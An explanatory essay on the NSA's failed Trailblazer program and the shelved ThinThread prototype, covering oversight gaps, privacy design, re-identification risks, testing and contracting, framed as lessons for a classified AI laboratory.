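# The NSA's Trailblazer program: how a secret data system failed, and what it implies for a classified AI laboratory

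## The NSA's data problem in 2000 and who could check its programs

Trailblazer was a United States National Security Agency (NSA) program to collect and analyze traffic on the world's digital networks. The agency chartered it in March 2000, hired contractors to build it and abandoned it in 2006. Press accounts have put its cost at more than a billion dollars. During the same years, NSA managers shelved ThinThread, a small prototype that an in-house team had built for much the same purpose, and federal agents later investigated people who had complained about that decision. The public account is incomplete because the NSA has blacked out much of the official record. Much of the rest comes from people defending their side of the dispute, so it matters whether a claim comes from an auditor, a manager, a complainant or a newspaper. The episode bears on the newer idea of a classified AI laboratory,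 a government-run or government-controlled organization that would secretly develop frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

### From telephone lines to packets

President Truman set up the NSA in 1952. According to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), the agency's mission is to supply signals intelligence to everyone from national leaders to units in the field, and to protect the country's own information from attack. Signals intelligence is information gathered by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The NSA's staffing and budget were secret, but *NSA Blackout Reveals Downside Of Secrecy* (Drogin, 2000), in the *Los Angeles Times*, gave estimates of about 35,000 staff and $5 billion a year.

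During the Cold War, much of this work meant intercepting signals from undersea copper cables and microwave relay stations. Telephone networks then reserved a channel for each call until the call ended, so anyone who tapped the channel heard the whole conversation in order. An analyst who knew which links the Soviet military used knew roughly where to listen.

Packet networks, the kind that carry the internet, don't use a reserved channel. The sending computer splits a message into small packets and labels each with an address and its place in the sequence. Routers forward each packet separately, mixed in with packets from thousands of other senders, and two packets from one e-mail may travel by different cables. The receiving computer puts them back in order. An eavesdropper has to catch the packets as they pass, work out which ones belong together, rebuild the message, and identify it as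 an e-mail, a web page or a voice call before anyone can judge whether it is worth reading. Any packets that take a route the eavesdropper isn't monitoring will be missing from the rebuilt message.

Fiber-optic cable also made interception harder. An antenna can pick up the radio energy that a microwave relay spills into the air, but light mostly stays inside a glass fiber, so an eavesdropper has to reach the cable itself. Drogin quoted a Senate staff member who thought the NSA had no idea where to begin. He also quoted James Bamford, who had written a book on the agency and argued that it was exaggerating the fiber threat to mislead enemies and win sympathy in Congress. Bamford said that North Korea, Kosovo and Somalia did not rely on fiber and that more traffic than ever was going through the air. His argument was fair for those places but weaker for a group such as al-Qaeda. Hayden (2002)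 told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that al-Qaeda did not need its own communications system because it could use whatever the commercial industry sold.

Michael Hayden, an Air Force lieutenant general, became the NSA's director in 1999. His 2002 statement gives the figures that he and others repeatedly used to describe the problem. Over the 1990s, the number of mobile phones in the world rose from 16 million to 741 million, and the number of internet users from about 4 million to 361 million. International telephone traffic rose from 38 billion minutes a year to more than 100 billion. In the same decade, the NSA lost about a third of both its staff and its budget.

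More traffic does not by itself produce more intelligence, because somebody still has to select from it. Hayden described routine questions such as who is talking, in which language, whether a machine can sort the languages or a linguist must, and whether to read the newest or the oldest intercepts first. Just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA intercepted two communications in which people with terrorist connections seemed to expect something significant on that day. Neither mentioned a place or a method, and the NSA did not finish processing them until September 12. Hayden conceded that the agency was handling a shrinking share of what it could have obtained, but he gave no figure, and he was explaining himself to the committees that set his budget.

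The NSA's data problem was also a legal one. Soviet military links had carried few Americans' communications, but by 2003 Hayden was describing a single global network that carried both adversaries' messages and legally protected ones (Route Fifty, *NSA has three-pronged systems plan*, 2003). The NSA generally needed a warrant to target someone in the United States, and when it picked up Americans' communications by accident, its rules limited what it could keep and pass on. Any new system would therefore have to identify whose communications it had collected as well as sort the data.

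### The outage of January 2000

On the evening of Monday, January 24, 2000, the main computer network at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, stopped working. The agency's press statement, attached to *Message from the Director re: Major Systems Failure* (Hayden, 2000), put the disruption at 72 hours. Drogin reported that the outage lasted four days and that the system restarted early on January 28. Interception continued throughout, but processing failed, and raw material piled up in storage while the machines that sift it could not exchange data. The repair took thousands of hours of work and cost $1.5 million. The NSA was confident that it had lost no significant intelligence, but nobody outside the agency could test that claim. During the outage, Hayden told his staff that the failure was an operational secret. ABC News broke the story that Saturday, after service had returned.

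Hayden blamed the outage on a software anomaly in a network running near capacity. Officials ruled out sabotage and the Y2K date bug. Government Executive's *NSA confirms 'serious computer problem'* (2000) relayed a *Washington Post* report in which one source described a "system overload". The reviews that followed focused less on the trigger than on why nobody had prevented the outage. An internal team finished NSA's *Q5 Preliminary Assessment of the Network Outage* (2000) within a week of the director's message. It judged the equipment and the architecture sound. It listed a lack of money and people as the first root cause, and the second as a lack of action by managers, who had heard most of the findings many times before and in many cases had ignored their own technical experts. The agency's inspector general had found similar problems in a survey that ended in March 1999.

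George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked a group from industry for a separate review. That panel's *Steering Committee Final Report* (2000) put management problems first. The panel found little accountability and "a tendency to attribute every problem to a lack of resources", a description that nearly fits the internal team's list. In October 2000 another outside group, the External Review Team (2000), told Hayden unanimously that the management problems would be the same even if Congress restored the old budgets. The insiders and outsiders largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether a lack of money was the main problem.

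Hayden used the network failure to argue for change. Three weeks later, in *Address to Kennedy Political Union of American University* (2000), he called it a "wake-up call" and said that the agency could no longer put off paying for new infrastructure. He had been trying to move about $200 million a year from current operations to future systems, but by his account only about a third of that got through the executive branch and Congress. Three years after the crash, Nextgov's *NSA director talks transformation* (2003) reported from a conference of executives that he still dated the agency's transformation from it. But his "100 Days of Change", a reorganization of the agency, was already under way when the network failed.

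He saw the agency's isolation as a problem, in addition to money. Its high walls had been built to hold secrets, he told Drogin, "But it also kept fresh ideas out." In the university speech he likewise complained that outside influences had never reached the agency. It is unusual for the head of a secret service to volunteer this, and the admission deserves some weight, but it also supported his next aim, which was to bring in private companies.

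The outage was weaker evidence for that plan than it looked. The network that failed was an office and processing network made of ordinary commercial parts. Porter Goss, the chairman of the House intelligence committee, told SunSpot (2000), the website of the *Baltimore Sun*, that it was "off-the-shelf, modern stuff any top company would have". Its failure showed that the NSA maintained its computers badly, but had little to do with whether the agency could rebuild messages from packets. An agency that could not keep a standard network running was also not obviously ready to supervise a much more ambitious one.

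### Build, contract or buy

An agency's own staff can build a system of this kind. They already hold clearances, sit near the analysts who will use it, and can try a rough version on real intercepts. But the NSA had cut its workforce in the 1990s largely by not hiring, so it had few engineers with recent internet experience.

The agency can instead pay a contractor to build the system to its specification. A large firm brings hundreds of engineers, but the agency has to decide in advance what the system must do, which is difficult when the networks change every year. It must also keep enough experts of its own to judge what the firm delivers.

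The agency can also buy commercial products and fit them together. The vendor handles the upkeep, and other customers find many of the bugs. But companies designed databases and network equipment for people who owned their networks and wanted the traffic to arrive, and few had much reason to sell a machine for piecing together strangers' messages.

Most large programs combine in-house work with contracting, and under Hayden the NSA relied more on contractors. It hired Computer Sciences Corporation to maintain its non-mission-critical computer systems under a ten-year, $2 billion contract known as Groundbreaker. Hayden told Congress that about a third of the NSA's signals intelligence development money had gone to in-house work in 2002, and that this share would fall to 17 percent the next year. He later expressed more doubt. In a memoir passage quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian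 research group and a severe critic of his, he admits that on problems nobody had yet solved, companies were at best not much better or faster than the NSA.

A large defense program has to pass a series of formal decisions called milestones. Officials approve work to reduce technical risk at Milestone A, full development at Milestone B, and production and fielding at Milestone C. An official called the milestone decision authority makes each decision and is supposed to have evidence in hand. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General listed the rules that applied to Trailblazer. A department instruction of May 2003 required an analysis of the cost and technical maturity of several concepts. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 required agencies to compare alternative investments by stated criteria. The NSA had two systems aimed at the same traffic, and under its own circular of January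 2001, program staff had to consider whether they were duplicating work already in progress.

### Who could look inside

In the same speech at American University, Hayden reassured students that the NSA was subject to elaborate oversight. He named the agency's general counsel and inspector general, the Defense and Justice Departments, a presidential board and the two intelligence committees of Congress. He was answering a question about privacy, and much of that oversight dated from the 1970s, when congressional investigators found that the NSA had given privacy too little weight. Fewer people had the job of checking whether an expensive computer program worked.

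The nearest overseer was the NSA's own inspector general, who audits the agency and investigates complaints of waste, fraud and abuse. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *History of the NSA OIG*, senior executives from inside the agency held the post for more than 35 years, until the first outside appointment in 1996. Throughout Trailblazer, the NSA director appointed the inspector general and could remove him. Nextgov's *Obama names first-ever independent NSA watchdog* (2016) recounts that Congress did not change this until the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures of NSA surveillance. The office was close enough to see a great deal, and its survey of the computer network had been right. But its findings went to the managers they criticized, and the public learned of that survey when the NSA released the outage documents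 in 2012.

The Defense Department's inspector general had more distance, since the NSA is part of the department and its director has no say over who holds that job. The office could read classified records, and it ran the Defense Hotline, which took reports of waste from anyone and promised to protect callers' identities. But the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* (2002) placed the inspector general under the authority, direction and control of the secretary of defense on any audit that needed access to intelligence matters, and allowed the secretary to prohibit such an audit. This was still the law in July 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* explains that nobody below the secretary may refuse the auditors, and that a secretary who does so must justify it to Congress.

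An inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order them. The managers under audit may decline a recommendation, and the department's rules then call for the two sides to resolve the disagreement promptly. Publication was an even weaker check. The auditors classified their 2004 report on Trailblazer top secret, and the NSA's management reviewed the draft for secrets before it was issued. The public got a heavily redacted version in 2011, and the Cato Institute obtained a somewhat fuller one in 2017 after suing.

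The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. On paper, these committees had the most access, because the law requires the president to keep them fully and currently informed. They could also use the budget to put pressure on the agency. But they could tell the public very little. Hearings on operations were nearly always closed. In October 2002, Hayden said his appearance was only the third time an NSA director had testified about operations in open session. The committees also keep program details in classified annexes to their reports. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 1681, the Intelligence Authorization Act* (2013) gives readers the total budget request for the whole national intelligence program, but no figure for any single system. A member who thought a program was failing could press the agency in private,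 but mostly could not appeal to voters or independent engineers.

That leaves the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, known as the General Accounting Office until 2004. It audits weapons and computer programs across the government, publishes most of its findings, and has staff with high security clearances. Hinton (2001) told Congress in *Observations on GAO Access to Information on CIA Programs and Activities* that the GAO has a legal right to agency records but cannot sue to obtain those the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The GAO had stopped auditing the CIA in 1962 because the CIA did not cooperate enough. The Justice Department has held since 1988 that Congress meant the intelligence committees to be the only overseers, but the GAO's *Intelligence Reform* (2008) strongly disputes this.

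The NSA had been more open to the GAO than the CIA had. A 1994 CIA memorandum, extracts of which FAS later published, describes a GAO team based permanently at the NSA and receiving even its classified budget books. FAS reported that the GAO's policy was to leave intelligence matters alone unless one of the two intelligence committees asked, and the committees had generally not asked for years. At a Senate hearing in February 2008, the head of the GAO, David Walker, confirmed that his office still had space at the NSA. "We just don't use it," he said, according to FAS, because no requests were coming in.

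## ThinThread: the prototype built inside the agency

Work on ThinThread began before Hayden became director. In the mid-1990s, a group of analysts, cryptographers and computer specialists at the NSA decided that the growing digital traffic could be valuable as well as a burden, and set out to build a system to sort it. They worked in a small unit, the Signals Intelligence Automation Research Center, under William Binney, a mathematician and codebreaker. Type Investigations (2013) credits Binney and Ed Loomis, one of the agency's top software engineers, with inventing the system, and says both started at the NSA during the Vietnam War. Kirk Wiebe, another agency veteran, worked on it with them.

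The developers had a working prototype by 1999, according to the Cato Institute. Cato's analyst Patrick Eddington sued for the audit and openly takes the developers' side. Diane Roark, a Republican staff member on the House intelligence committee, was impressed enough to help steer about $3 million to the project. Eddington told The Intercept that the group had built its system "for next to no money at all" (*Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers*, 2017).

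That is probably fair for a prototype, but the $3 million was extra money for further development. It excludes the salaries and equipment the NSA had already paid for, and what a worldwide rollout would have cost. Contractors as well as NSA staff worked on ThinThread. Salon's *The NSA's stunning 9/11 failure* (2016) retells a scene from *A Good American*, a documentary about Binney, in which he mentions them.

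Roark's help also brought the team into conflict with Hayden, the agency's director. In his memoir, Hayden complains that several technicians went outside the chain of command and lobbied a congressional staffer to reverse internal decisions that had gone against them. Eddington replies that Roark asked for the briefings herself, and that doing so was her job as an overseer. Eddington also says that Hayden warned the whole workforce in April 2000 against taking such disagreements to Congress.

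The team carried on and installed a prototype at one site that November. In August 2001, about three weeks before the September 11 attacks, NSA managers ended development in favor of Trailblazer.

### What the system did

The NSA has blacked out nearly all of the audit's appendix on ThinThread. The best public list of ThinThread's functions comes from four anonymous intelligence officials quoted in the Baltimore Sun's 2006 article *NSA killed system that sifted phone data legally*. The steps below follow that list and the developers' descriptions. Where the engineering is secret, the steps describe the standard method.

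The first job is to put the intercepted packets back together into sessions. A session is one complete exchange between two machines, such as sending an e-mail. To tell which packets belong together, the system matches the addresses of the two machines, the numbers that identify the program at each end, and a code for the type of connection. It also discards duplicates and marks gaps. It has to keep every unfinished session in memory while it waits for the remaining packets, so a busier cable needs a machine with more memory.

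The system then uses metadata (who contacted whom, and when) to select what to keep. The developers say that ThinThread scanned the traffic for signs of foreign suspects in touch with Americans, stored those communications in encrypted form, and did not keep the rest. This saves a great deal of storage and spares analysts from reading irrelevant material. It also means that nobody can later retrieve a conversation that looked innocent when the system scanned it.

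The system builds a graph of contacts from the metadata. Each phone number or e-mail address is a point, and a line joins any two that have been in touch, with a count of how often. An analyst starts at a number already linked to a terrorist group and works outward. If everyone has 40 contacts and none overlap, the first step from the suspect reaches 40 people, the second adds 1,600 and the third adds 64,000. Much of the skill lies in deciding which of them to examine further.

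Many of those people would be Americans, and the NSA could not get a warrant without probable cause and a known suspect. According to a magazine account quoted in emptywheel's *NSA Twice Chose to Forgo Privacy Protections in Domestic Data Mining Programs* (2011), a post on a national security blog, Binney therefore added an "anonymizing feature" to ThinThread that kept Americans' communications encrypted until a court issued a warrant. The software would flag a pattern that looked suspicious enough to justify requesting one.

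Finally, ThinThread logged how analysts handled the data, which would make it harder for them to look up a neighbor or a former wife undetected. The same component tracked which methods of analysis worked best. According to the Sun, some analysts suspected that managers would use it to grade them.

### A small example, with invented numbers

Suppose a known suspect abroad uses a phone, F, and four people in the United States have the numbers 555-0101 to 555-0104. The system replaces each American number with a unique token, which is the same every time the number appears. F's number stays readable because it is foreign.

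| Who was in contact | What the analyst sees | Calls that week |
|---|---|---|
| F and 555-0101 | F and K7 | 3 |
| 555-0101 and 555-0102 | K7 and Q2 | 5 |
| 555-0101 and 555-0103 | K7 and M9 | 2 |
| 555-0102 and 555-0103 | Q2 and M9 | 1 |
| 555-0103 and 555-0104 | M9 and T4 | 4 |

The analyst sees a token, such as K7, in place of each American phone number, but can still see the whole pattern of contacts. Two tokens are linked exactly when the numbers they replace have been in contact, and the number of calls is unchanged. In this example, K7 is in direct contact with the suspect, Q2 and M9 are two steps away, and T4 is three. The analyst needs nothing more than this pattern to argue to a judge for a warrant on K7.

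This works only if the same number always gets the same token. If the system generated a new token for every call, the ten calls involving 555-0101 would seem to involve ten different people, and nobody could tell that the person talking to F was also talking to Q2.

The scrambling also needs a secret key. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so if the system used a public formula with no key, a computer that tried ten million numbers a second could scramble all of them in about 17 minutes and match each scrambled number to the original.

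Even with a good key, the pattern of calls can reveal who people are. K7 has ten calls in total, M9 has seven, Q2 six and T4 four. Suppose someone at the agency knows that a Mr. Lee was on the phone six times that week, five times with his wife and once with a friend. Only Q2 fits, so Q2 is Mr. Lee. K7, who has been talking to the suspect, must then be his wife. Someone there has identified both people without decrypting anything or asking a judge for permission. In a graph of millions of people, many would share the same totals, but real call records also include times and durations, which make most patterns far more distinctive than this one.

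So the encryption would have made casual snooping difficult. It gave weaker protection against anyone who already knew something about a person in the graph, and none against whoever held the key.

### The test of March 2002

The most detailed official evaluation of ThinThread available to the public comes from the NSA's own testers. The agency's Test, Technology and Evaluation team looked at the system in February 2002, ran a formal evaluation from March 1 to March 18, and reported a week later. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General reproduced the results in Appendix G of its 2004 audit. The project's leaders, Binney, Loomis and Wiebe, had retired before the testing began. Yet the testers mentioned "planned deployments", which means that some work had survived the cancellation.

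The testers found no technical issue that would prevent deployment. They said the team's software development process was effective and that work with the pilot site was going smoothly.

They were much less happy with nearly everything besides the software. ThinThread had no user manual, and its installation instructions were still being prepared. It also had no program plan, no written statement of its goals, and only a rough deployment schedule. The team had concentrated on demonstrating the prototype at the pilot site and had not worked out who would do which job once the system was deployed at other sites.

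Users got support by phoning or e-mailing someone on the team, but they had to know whom to contact because no staff list was readily available. Some users found the team responsive and others did not. One person handled users' requests for changes, which was workable with only a few users, but the testers warned that the shortage of staff could become a problem as ThinThread gained users.

ThinThread also had no configuration management, the practice of recording which version of each piece of software is running at each site. Without it, a team that installs a faulty update at a dozen sites may not know which version to restore. An operator also had to be present to correct any fault in the system.

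Supporters of ThinThread can fairly quote the testers' statement that some of their findings would not have prevented a successful deployment, but it comes from their recommendations on configuration management, performance measures and similar processes. The testers called the missing documentation, the thin deployment planning and the lack of staff serious risks to deployment, though they thought a combined development and deployment team could overcome the lack of documents. These faults are ordinary in a prototype, and an agency that wanted the system could have fixed them with people and money, but they made "ready to deploy" too generous a description of ThinThread in March 2002.

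ThinThread had no clear specifications and no method for validating its results, so the testers saw no way to determine whether it had succeeded. This weakens both Hayden's later claim that it performed poorly and the developers' claim that it performed brilliantly, because the two sides had not agreed beforehand on a standard for judging it.

The redactions limit what anyone can conclude from this. Little remains of the second of the testers' seven findings except a complaint that users could not view some files to correct problems. Many of the detailed recommendations are also redacted. Another appendix, H, still has headings for a comparison of capabilities, an "optimal system" and a cost analysis, but the NSA removed almost everything beneath them, including any figures that might settle the argument over price.

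Just Security's *Whistleblower Retaliation* counts about 100 paragraphs that remained redacted in the 2011 release of the audit, 80 of which the auditors had marked unclassified. A Pentagon lawyer who released the audit again in 2016 cited other grounds for withholding text in addition to national security. These cover the government's internal deliberations and information protected by statute, which for the NSA includes unclassified facts about its organization and functions.

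### Would it scale?

Hayden's main technical objection was that ThinThread "just wouldn't scale". He attributed this view to his best technical minds, who did think parts of the system were elegant. In his memoir, he describes a trial at Yakima, a station in Washington State that intercepted foreign satellite traffic. He writes that training the system on one target took several months, and that it then did little better than a human. It raised too many false alarms and needed a lot of human help.

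Hayden's example is mostly about labor, whereas people who say that software won't scale usually mean that it can't keep up with the volume of data. If each target took three months to set up and the NSA had a thousand targets, one crew would need 250 years. But the first target on a new system is usually the slowest, because the crew is still learning the system, and Hayden gives no figure for a second or third.

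Eddington uses two passages from the audit to argue against him. In one, an analyst who used the prototype told the auditors that it gave him intelligence he had not been able to get before. In the other, the auditors responded to NSA management's claim about scaling, and Eddington reads their response as a rejection of it. His reading carries some weight because he got a fuller copy of the audit than earlier requesters, though he is hardly neutral. The analyst's experience shows that ThinThread was useful to one person at one site, but not how it would have performed at fifty sites.

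The 2002 testers are more helpful here because they had no obvious stake in either man's account. They found no technical barrier to deployment, which counts against Hayden's. But they also found that the system depended on a handful of people who answered the phone, and that it could not have expanded quickly without more staff. The NSA could have hired them, but it put its money into Trailblazer instead.

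Other critics went further than Hayden. In 2010, anonymous NSA officials told *Newsweek*'s Mark Hosenball that ThinThread, like Trailblazer, was a "wasteful failure". It is hard to give their claim much weight because we don't know what stake they had in the dispute. The agency had also taken a different position in 2004, when managers asked the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General to emphasize that the NSA valued ThinThread's capability.

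### Was it legal?

The developers say they designed ThinThread to obey the law, but Hayden says lawyers told him it broke the law. By his account, the NSA's lawyers warned the system's advocates before September 11 that no system could legally do what ThinThread was meant to do with Americans' data. He also writes that in 2000, worried about another plot like al-Qaeda's millennium plot, he himself argued for a limited use of the ThinThread approach, and the Justice Department told him, "You can't do this."

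Much of the disagreement is about when the law begins to apply. Hayden's lawyers objected to the broad collection of metadata, which would unavoidably include records of calls between Americans and foreigners. If gathering and analyzing those records already counts as surveillance of Americans, encrypting them afterwards doesn't solve the legal problem. The developers argue that nobody's privacy is harmed until a person can read a name, and ThinThread withheld names until a judge approved their release.

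That argument is odd because ThinThread would have searched Americans' records for suspicious patterns before a judge was involved, in order to produce the grounds for a warrant. The example of Mr. Lee also shows that hiding a name doesn't fully hide the person. But the NSA was already picking up Americans' communications by accident and had rules for handling them, and automatic encryption was stricter than trusting analysts to follow those rules.

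One official cited by the Sun backed the developers and said the design would have been legitimate even in peacetime. In the Cato Institute account, Eddington goes further and says that what the NSA's general counsel's office told the auditors "flatly contradicts" Hayden. He cites page 20 of the audit, which he says refers to Directive 18, the NSA's internal rules on Americans' communications. The agency had blacked out the whole page in an earlier release.

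The auditors' main conclusion does not settle the matter. Defense lawyers for Thomas Drake, the NSA manager who took over what was left of ThinThread, summarized that conclusion in a court filing. Their summary covers inefficiency and capability but does not mention privacy, as emptywheel (2011) pointed out. Officials also blacked out part of a relevant report by the NSA's own inspector general. emptywheel's *In Newly Released IG Reports, Administration Redacted Discussion of the Bill Binney Option* argues that the missing passages include a discussion of Binney's approach. For now, the public has Hayden's account of what the Justice Department told him and Eddington's account of what the general counsel's office told the auditors. Both could be true, since the two offices may have been answering different questions.

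### Could it have stopped September 11?

The developers and Roark claim that if the NSA had fully deployed ThinThread by early 2001, it could have prevented the September 11 attacks. The claim has some basis, because ThinThread was built to detect contact between suspicious numbers abroad and people inside the United States, and an organization abroad carried out the attacks with people inside the United States.

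The claim rests partly on a test that Drake describes in *A Good American*. He says that after the attacks the NSA ran ThinThread over PINWALE, one of its databases of stored intercepts, and that it uncovered the September 11 plot and other planned attacks that never took place. Nobody has published the results, and according to Eddington neither the congressional inquiry into the attacks nor the 9/11 Commission examined the matter.

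Even if Drake remembers the test perfectly, it was done in hindsight. People who already know the hijackers' names know which phone numbers to start from and which results to stop at. An analyst in the summer of 2001 would have had to pick the same result out of everything the system flagged.

An invented example shows how hard this could be. Suppose a graph of a million people includes 20 plotters, and the system flags 19 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. The analyst now has a list of about 1,019 people, and somebody has to investigate roughly 54 of them for each real plotter. That list might still be far better than none, but a replay that reports only the 19 makes the job look much easier than it was. Hayden's complaint about Yakima was that ThinThread raised too many false alarms.

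A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. The two intercepts that the NSA processed on September 12 contained no place or method, so even if analysts had read them two days earlier, no one would have known which flights to stop. ThinThread could have helped only if it had found more useful information early enough for analysts to understand it and for the FBI to find the people involved.

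The timing is also a problem. The prototype went into its first site in November 2000, only a few months before early 2001. Testers found in 2002 that the team still lacked finished installation instructions and enough staff to install the system elsewhere. The developers have a good answer, which is that Hayden had refused them the support they needed, but this moves the lost opportunity back to the spring of 2000 or earlier. The cancellation in August 2001 looks dreadful because it came so soon before the September 11 attacks, but by then three more weeks of work would have made almost no difference.

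ThinThread might have turned up a useful lead, but the evidence does not support the claim that it would have prevented the September 11 attacks. Most of the information that could test either claim is secret.

### The parts that survived

According to Loomis's account, as Eddington relates it, within days of the attacks NSA managers ordered key components of ThinThread built into a new program but left out the software that protected Americans. The program became known as Stellar Wind, and the NSA used it to collect, without warrants, communications involving people in the United States.

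Officials gave the Sun a similar account in 2006. They said the agency had kept part of ThinThread, which became "the backbone of the NSA's warrantless surveillance efforts", but had dropped the encryption and the monitoring of analysts. The journalist James Risen later identified the surviving part as the tool that mapped people's contacts, known inside the agency as Mainway.

Hayden admitted some of this in a 2016 radio interview, saying that the NSA "pulled a whole bunch of elements out of" ThinThread for its eventual solution. He repeated that ThinThread as a whole could not handle the volume of modern communications. The reuse is therefore not seriously disputed, but the claim that managers deliberately removed the privacy protections remains an allegation from the developers and anonymous officials.

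The official records that might confirm the sequence are incomplete. A draft of the NSA inspector general's report, which Edward Snowden leaked, records that on September 14, 2001, Hayden approved targeting foreign phone numbers with terrorist associations on links between the United States and other countries. That date fits Loomis's account of a quick change after the attacks, but the entry covers only whom the agency could target, not what software it used. According to emptywheel, when the government officially released the report years later, it blacked out the entire section on Hayden's actions in those first days.

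If the allegation is right, it weakens much of Hayden's case against ThinThread. At least one piece of the system did scale once the agency wanted it to, and the legal objection to analyzing Americans' metadata did not stop the NSA from analyzing it with less protection than Binney had designed. It also exposes a weakness in the design, which kept encryption and logging separate from the analysis. A manager could remove both and the rest would still run, so the warrant requirement depended on the people in charge choosing to keep it.

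Binney, Loomis and Wiebe retired at the end of October 2001. Eddington writes that they were terrified to see a system they had built for foreign threats used against Americans. In September 2002, they and Roark complained about Trailblazer to the Defense Department's inspector general.

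## Trailblazer: the program given to contractors

Trailblazer, the program that the four complained about, began on March 24, 2000, when Hayden signed its charter. According to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, the charter called for a new signals intelligence enterprise to exploit the global network, and it gave Trailblazer's managers two jobs. The first was to set out in detail what the NSA needed to do on digital networks, fit those needs to an architecture (the overall plan of a system's parts and how they connect), and build it. The second was to change the NSA itself by prompting new ways of working with its customers, the officials and military units who use its intelligence, and by starting to retool the agency "programmatically, technologically, and culturally".

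### Looking for a design

The NSA turned to industry within months. According to its press release *National Security Agency Awards Concept Studies for TRAILBLAZER* (2001), more than 130 potential partners attended an industry day at headquarters in August 2000. The agency circulated a draft request for proposals in October and a final one in early December. In January it received seven proposals, involving more than 100 organizations, from defense contractors to internet start-ups and universities. Evaluating them took a few weeks longer than planned.

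On March 29, 2001, the NSA hired three prime contractors, Booz Allen & Hamilton, Lockheed Martin and TRW, to carry out concept studies. The contractors were to define Trailblazer's architecture, its cost and how the NSA should buy it. According to the auditors, the effort to demonstrate the program's essential capabilities began the same month.

A year after the charter, the NSA was paying companies to work out what the program would be. There are good reasons to do this, since concept studies are cheap compared with full development and an agency can compare three competing designs. But the agency needs engineers who can tell a good design from a bad one, and the NSA was short of them.

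The press release said the studies would prepare for a "limited production decision" in 2002, but the contract the NSA awarded that year was for a demonstration. The schedule may therefore have begun to slip long before the delays the auditors recorded, although the phrase is vague enough that the agency might have meant a demonstration all along.

### The contract of 2002

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large contractor based in San Diego, won the contract. The award is often dated to October 2002 because SAIC announced it on October 21, but Nextgov's *NSA taps SAIC for Trailblazer* (2002) cites an NSA spokesperson who gave the date as September 18. Binney and the others also filed their complaint that September. Washington Technology's *SAIC team gets demonstration phase of Trailblazer* (2002) reported the company's estimate of $280 million over 26 months.

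SAIC's partners were Boeing, Booz Allen Hamilton, Computer Sciences Corporation, Northrop Grumman and its own subsidiary Telcordia. Booz Allen had led one of the three concept-study teams, with SAIC and Northrop Grumman as members, and Computer Sciences was running the NSA's ordinary computers under the Groundbreaker contract. Companies that have studied a problem for a year probably understand it better than newcomers, but they also have a reason to recommend the kind of system they are well placed to build. The NSA had some protection against this because it had paid for two rival studies.

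The contract covered only the Technology Demonstration Platform, which was meant to prove that Trailblazer's main capabilities would work before full development. Hayden (2002), in *TRAILBLAZER Announces Award of Technology Demonstration Platform (TDP) Contract*, told his staff that the team would master the hardest technical and integration risks in a limited setting before scaling up to the whole mission. The plan was sensible on paper, because an agency that is unsure whether a design will work should test a small version first, and $280 million might be a fair price if it prevented a much larger mistake.

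Hayden listed four risks that the platform had to deal with. "Framework implementation" meant building the common software that other tools would plug into. "Enterprise integration" meant getting the new system to work with the rest of the agency. "Information assurance" usually means keeping data secure and reliable, and "knowledge management and discovery" usually means helping analysts find what matters in the material they have. Only the last comes close to the data problem that started the program.

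He also promised to hold the leadership team accountable for the platform's success. The message referred questions to an acting chief of Trailblazer, so Trailblazer had no permanent chief on the day the NSA awarded the program's first large integration contract.

The Associated Press (2002) noted that SAIC could be in line for more contracts, beyond the $280 million, if the NSA decided to buy its solution. That gave SAIC a strong reason to make the demonstration succeed, but also a reason to present a mixed result as a success, which the NSA would have to distinguish from a real one.

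### A purpose too wide to test

By the time of the audit, the NSA planned an integrated system made largely of commercial technology, with initial operation in fiscal year 2009 (October 2008 to September 2009). It would acquire the system through "spiral development", in which a team builds a limited version, lets people use it, and decides what the next version should do based on what it learns. This had an obvious appeal for the NSA, since nobody in 2000 could say what internet traffic would look like nine years later.

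Spiral development works best when the first version is useful by itself, as a web browser with few features is. It is harder with a system whose main purpose is to connect other systems, because users gain little until the connections work.

A hypothetical example shows why the NSA wanted a common framework and why it was risky. Suppose the agency has 40 tools and each must exchange data with every other. Linking each pair separately takes 40 × 39 ÷ 2, or 780 links, while connecting every tool to one framework takes only 40. But every tool then depends on the framework. If it is late, all 40 tools are late, and if engineers change how it handles data, they may have to alter all 40 connections.

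The auditors described Trailblazer as including common standards and interfaces across the NSA, which fits this approach. In their reply to the NSA's comments, they acknowledged that the program's current scope was to provide an "information technology framework". Such a framework is different from a system that finds terrorists' e-mails, and the NSA may well have needed both.

Other descriptions differed too. The 2001 press release called Trailblazer a program to develop analytic capabilities. In announcing the SAIC contract, the NSA called it one of several modernization programs and emphasized technology that could operate on a large scale. When the auditors questioned what the money had achieved, NSA managers replied that besides exploiting digital networks, Trailblazer covered changes in the agency's culture, processes and policies.

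These aims can support one another, since a new system is of little use if analysts keep working in the old way. But each requires a different test. Suppose the platform lets one group of analysts search their traffic ten times faster, while every other office ignores it. The engineering has succeeded without reforming the NSA. Now suppose every office adopts the platform but finds nothing new with it. Managers could still cite the wide adoption as proof of transformation. Unless somebody decides beforehand which result matters most, the program's supporters can judge it by whichever result looks best.

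The NSA's buying method made this worse. According to UPI's *NSA Intel System Over Budget* (2005), to let industry be flexible and inventive, the agency had rejected the traditional practice of defining specific requirements and schedules. In the same period, it was advertising a "heightened level of acquisition discipline". Discipline is still possible with flexible requirements, but the people judging the results have a harder job because they can't hold a contractor to requirements that were never written down.

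The NSA did have tests for Trailblazer. Managers told the auditors that an in-house team was checking the demonstration platform against 29 evaluation criteria, and that the Defense Department's Joint Interoperability Test Command (JITC) would assess its performance in operation. JITC staff were working in Trailblazer's offices by November 2003. The results were to go to the official who would decide on Milestone B. This was more formal testing than ThinThread ever had. But the released audit does not list the criteria, so an outsider can't tell whether they measured intelligence, software or something easier. The criteria also applied only to the platform, not to the wider aim of changing the NSA.

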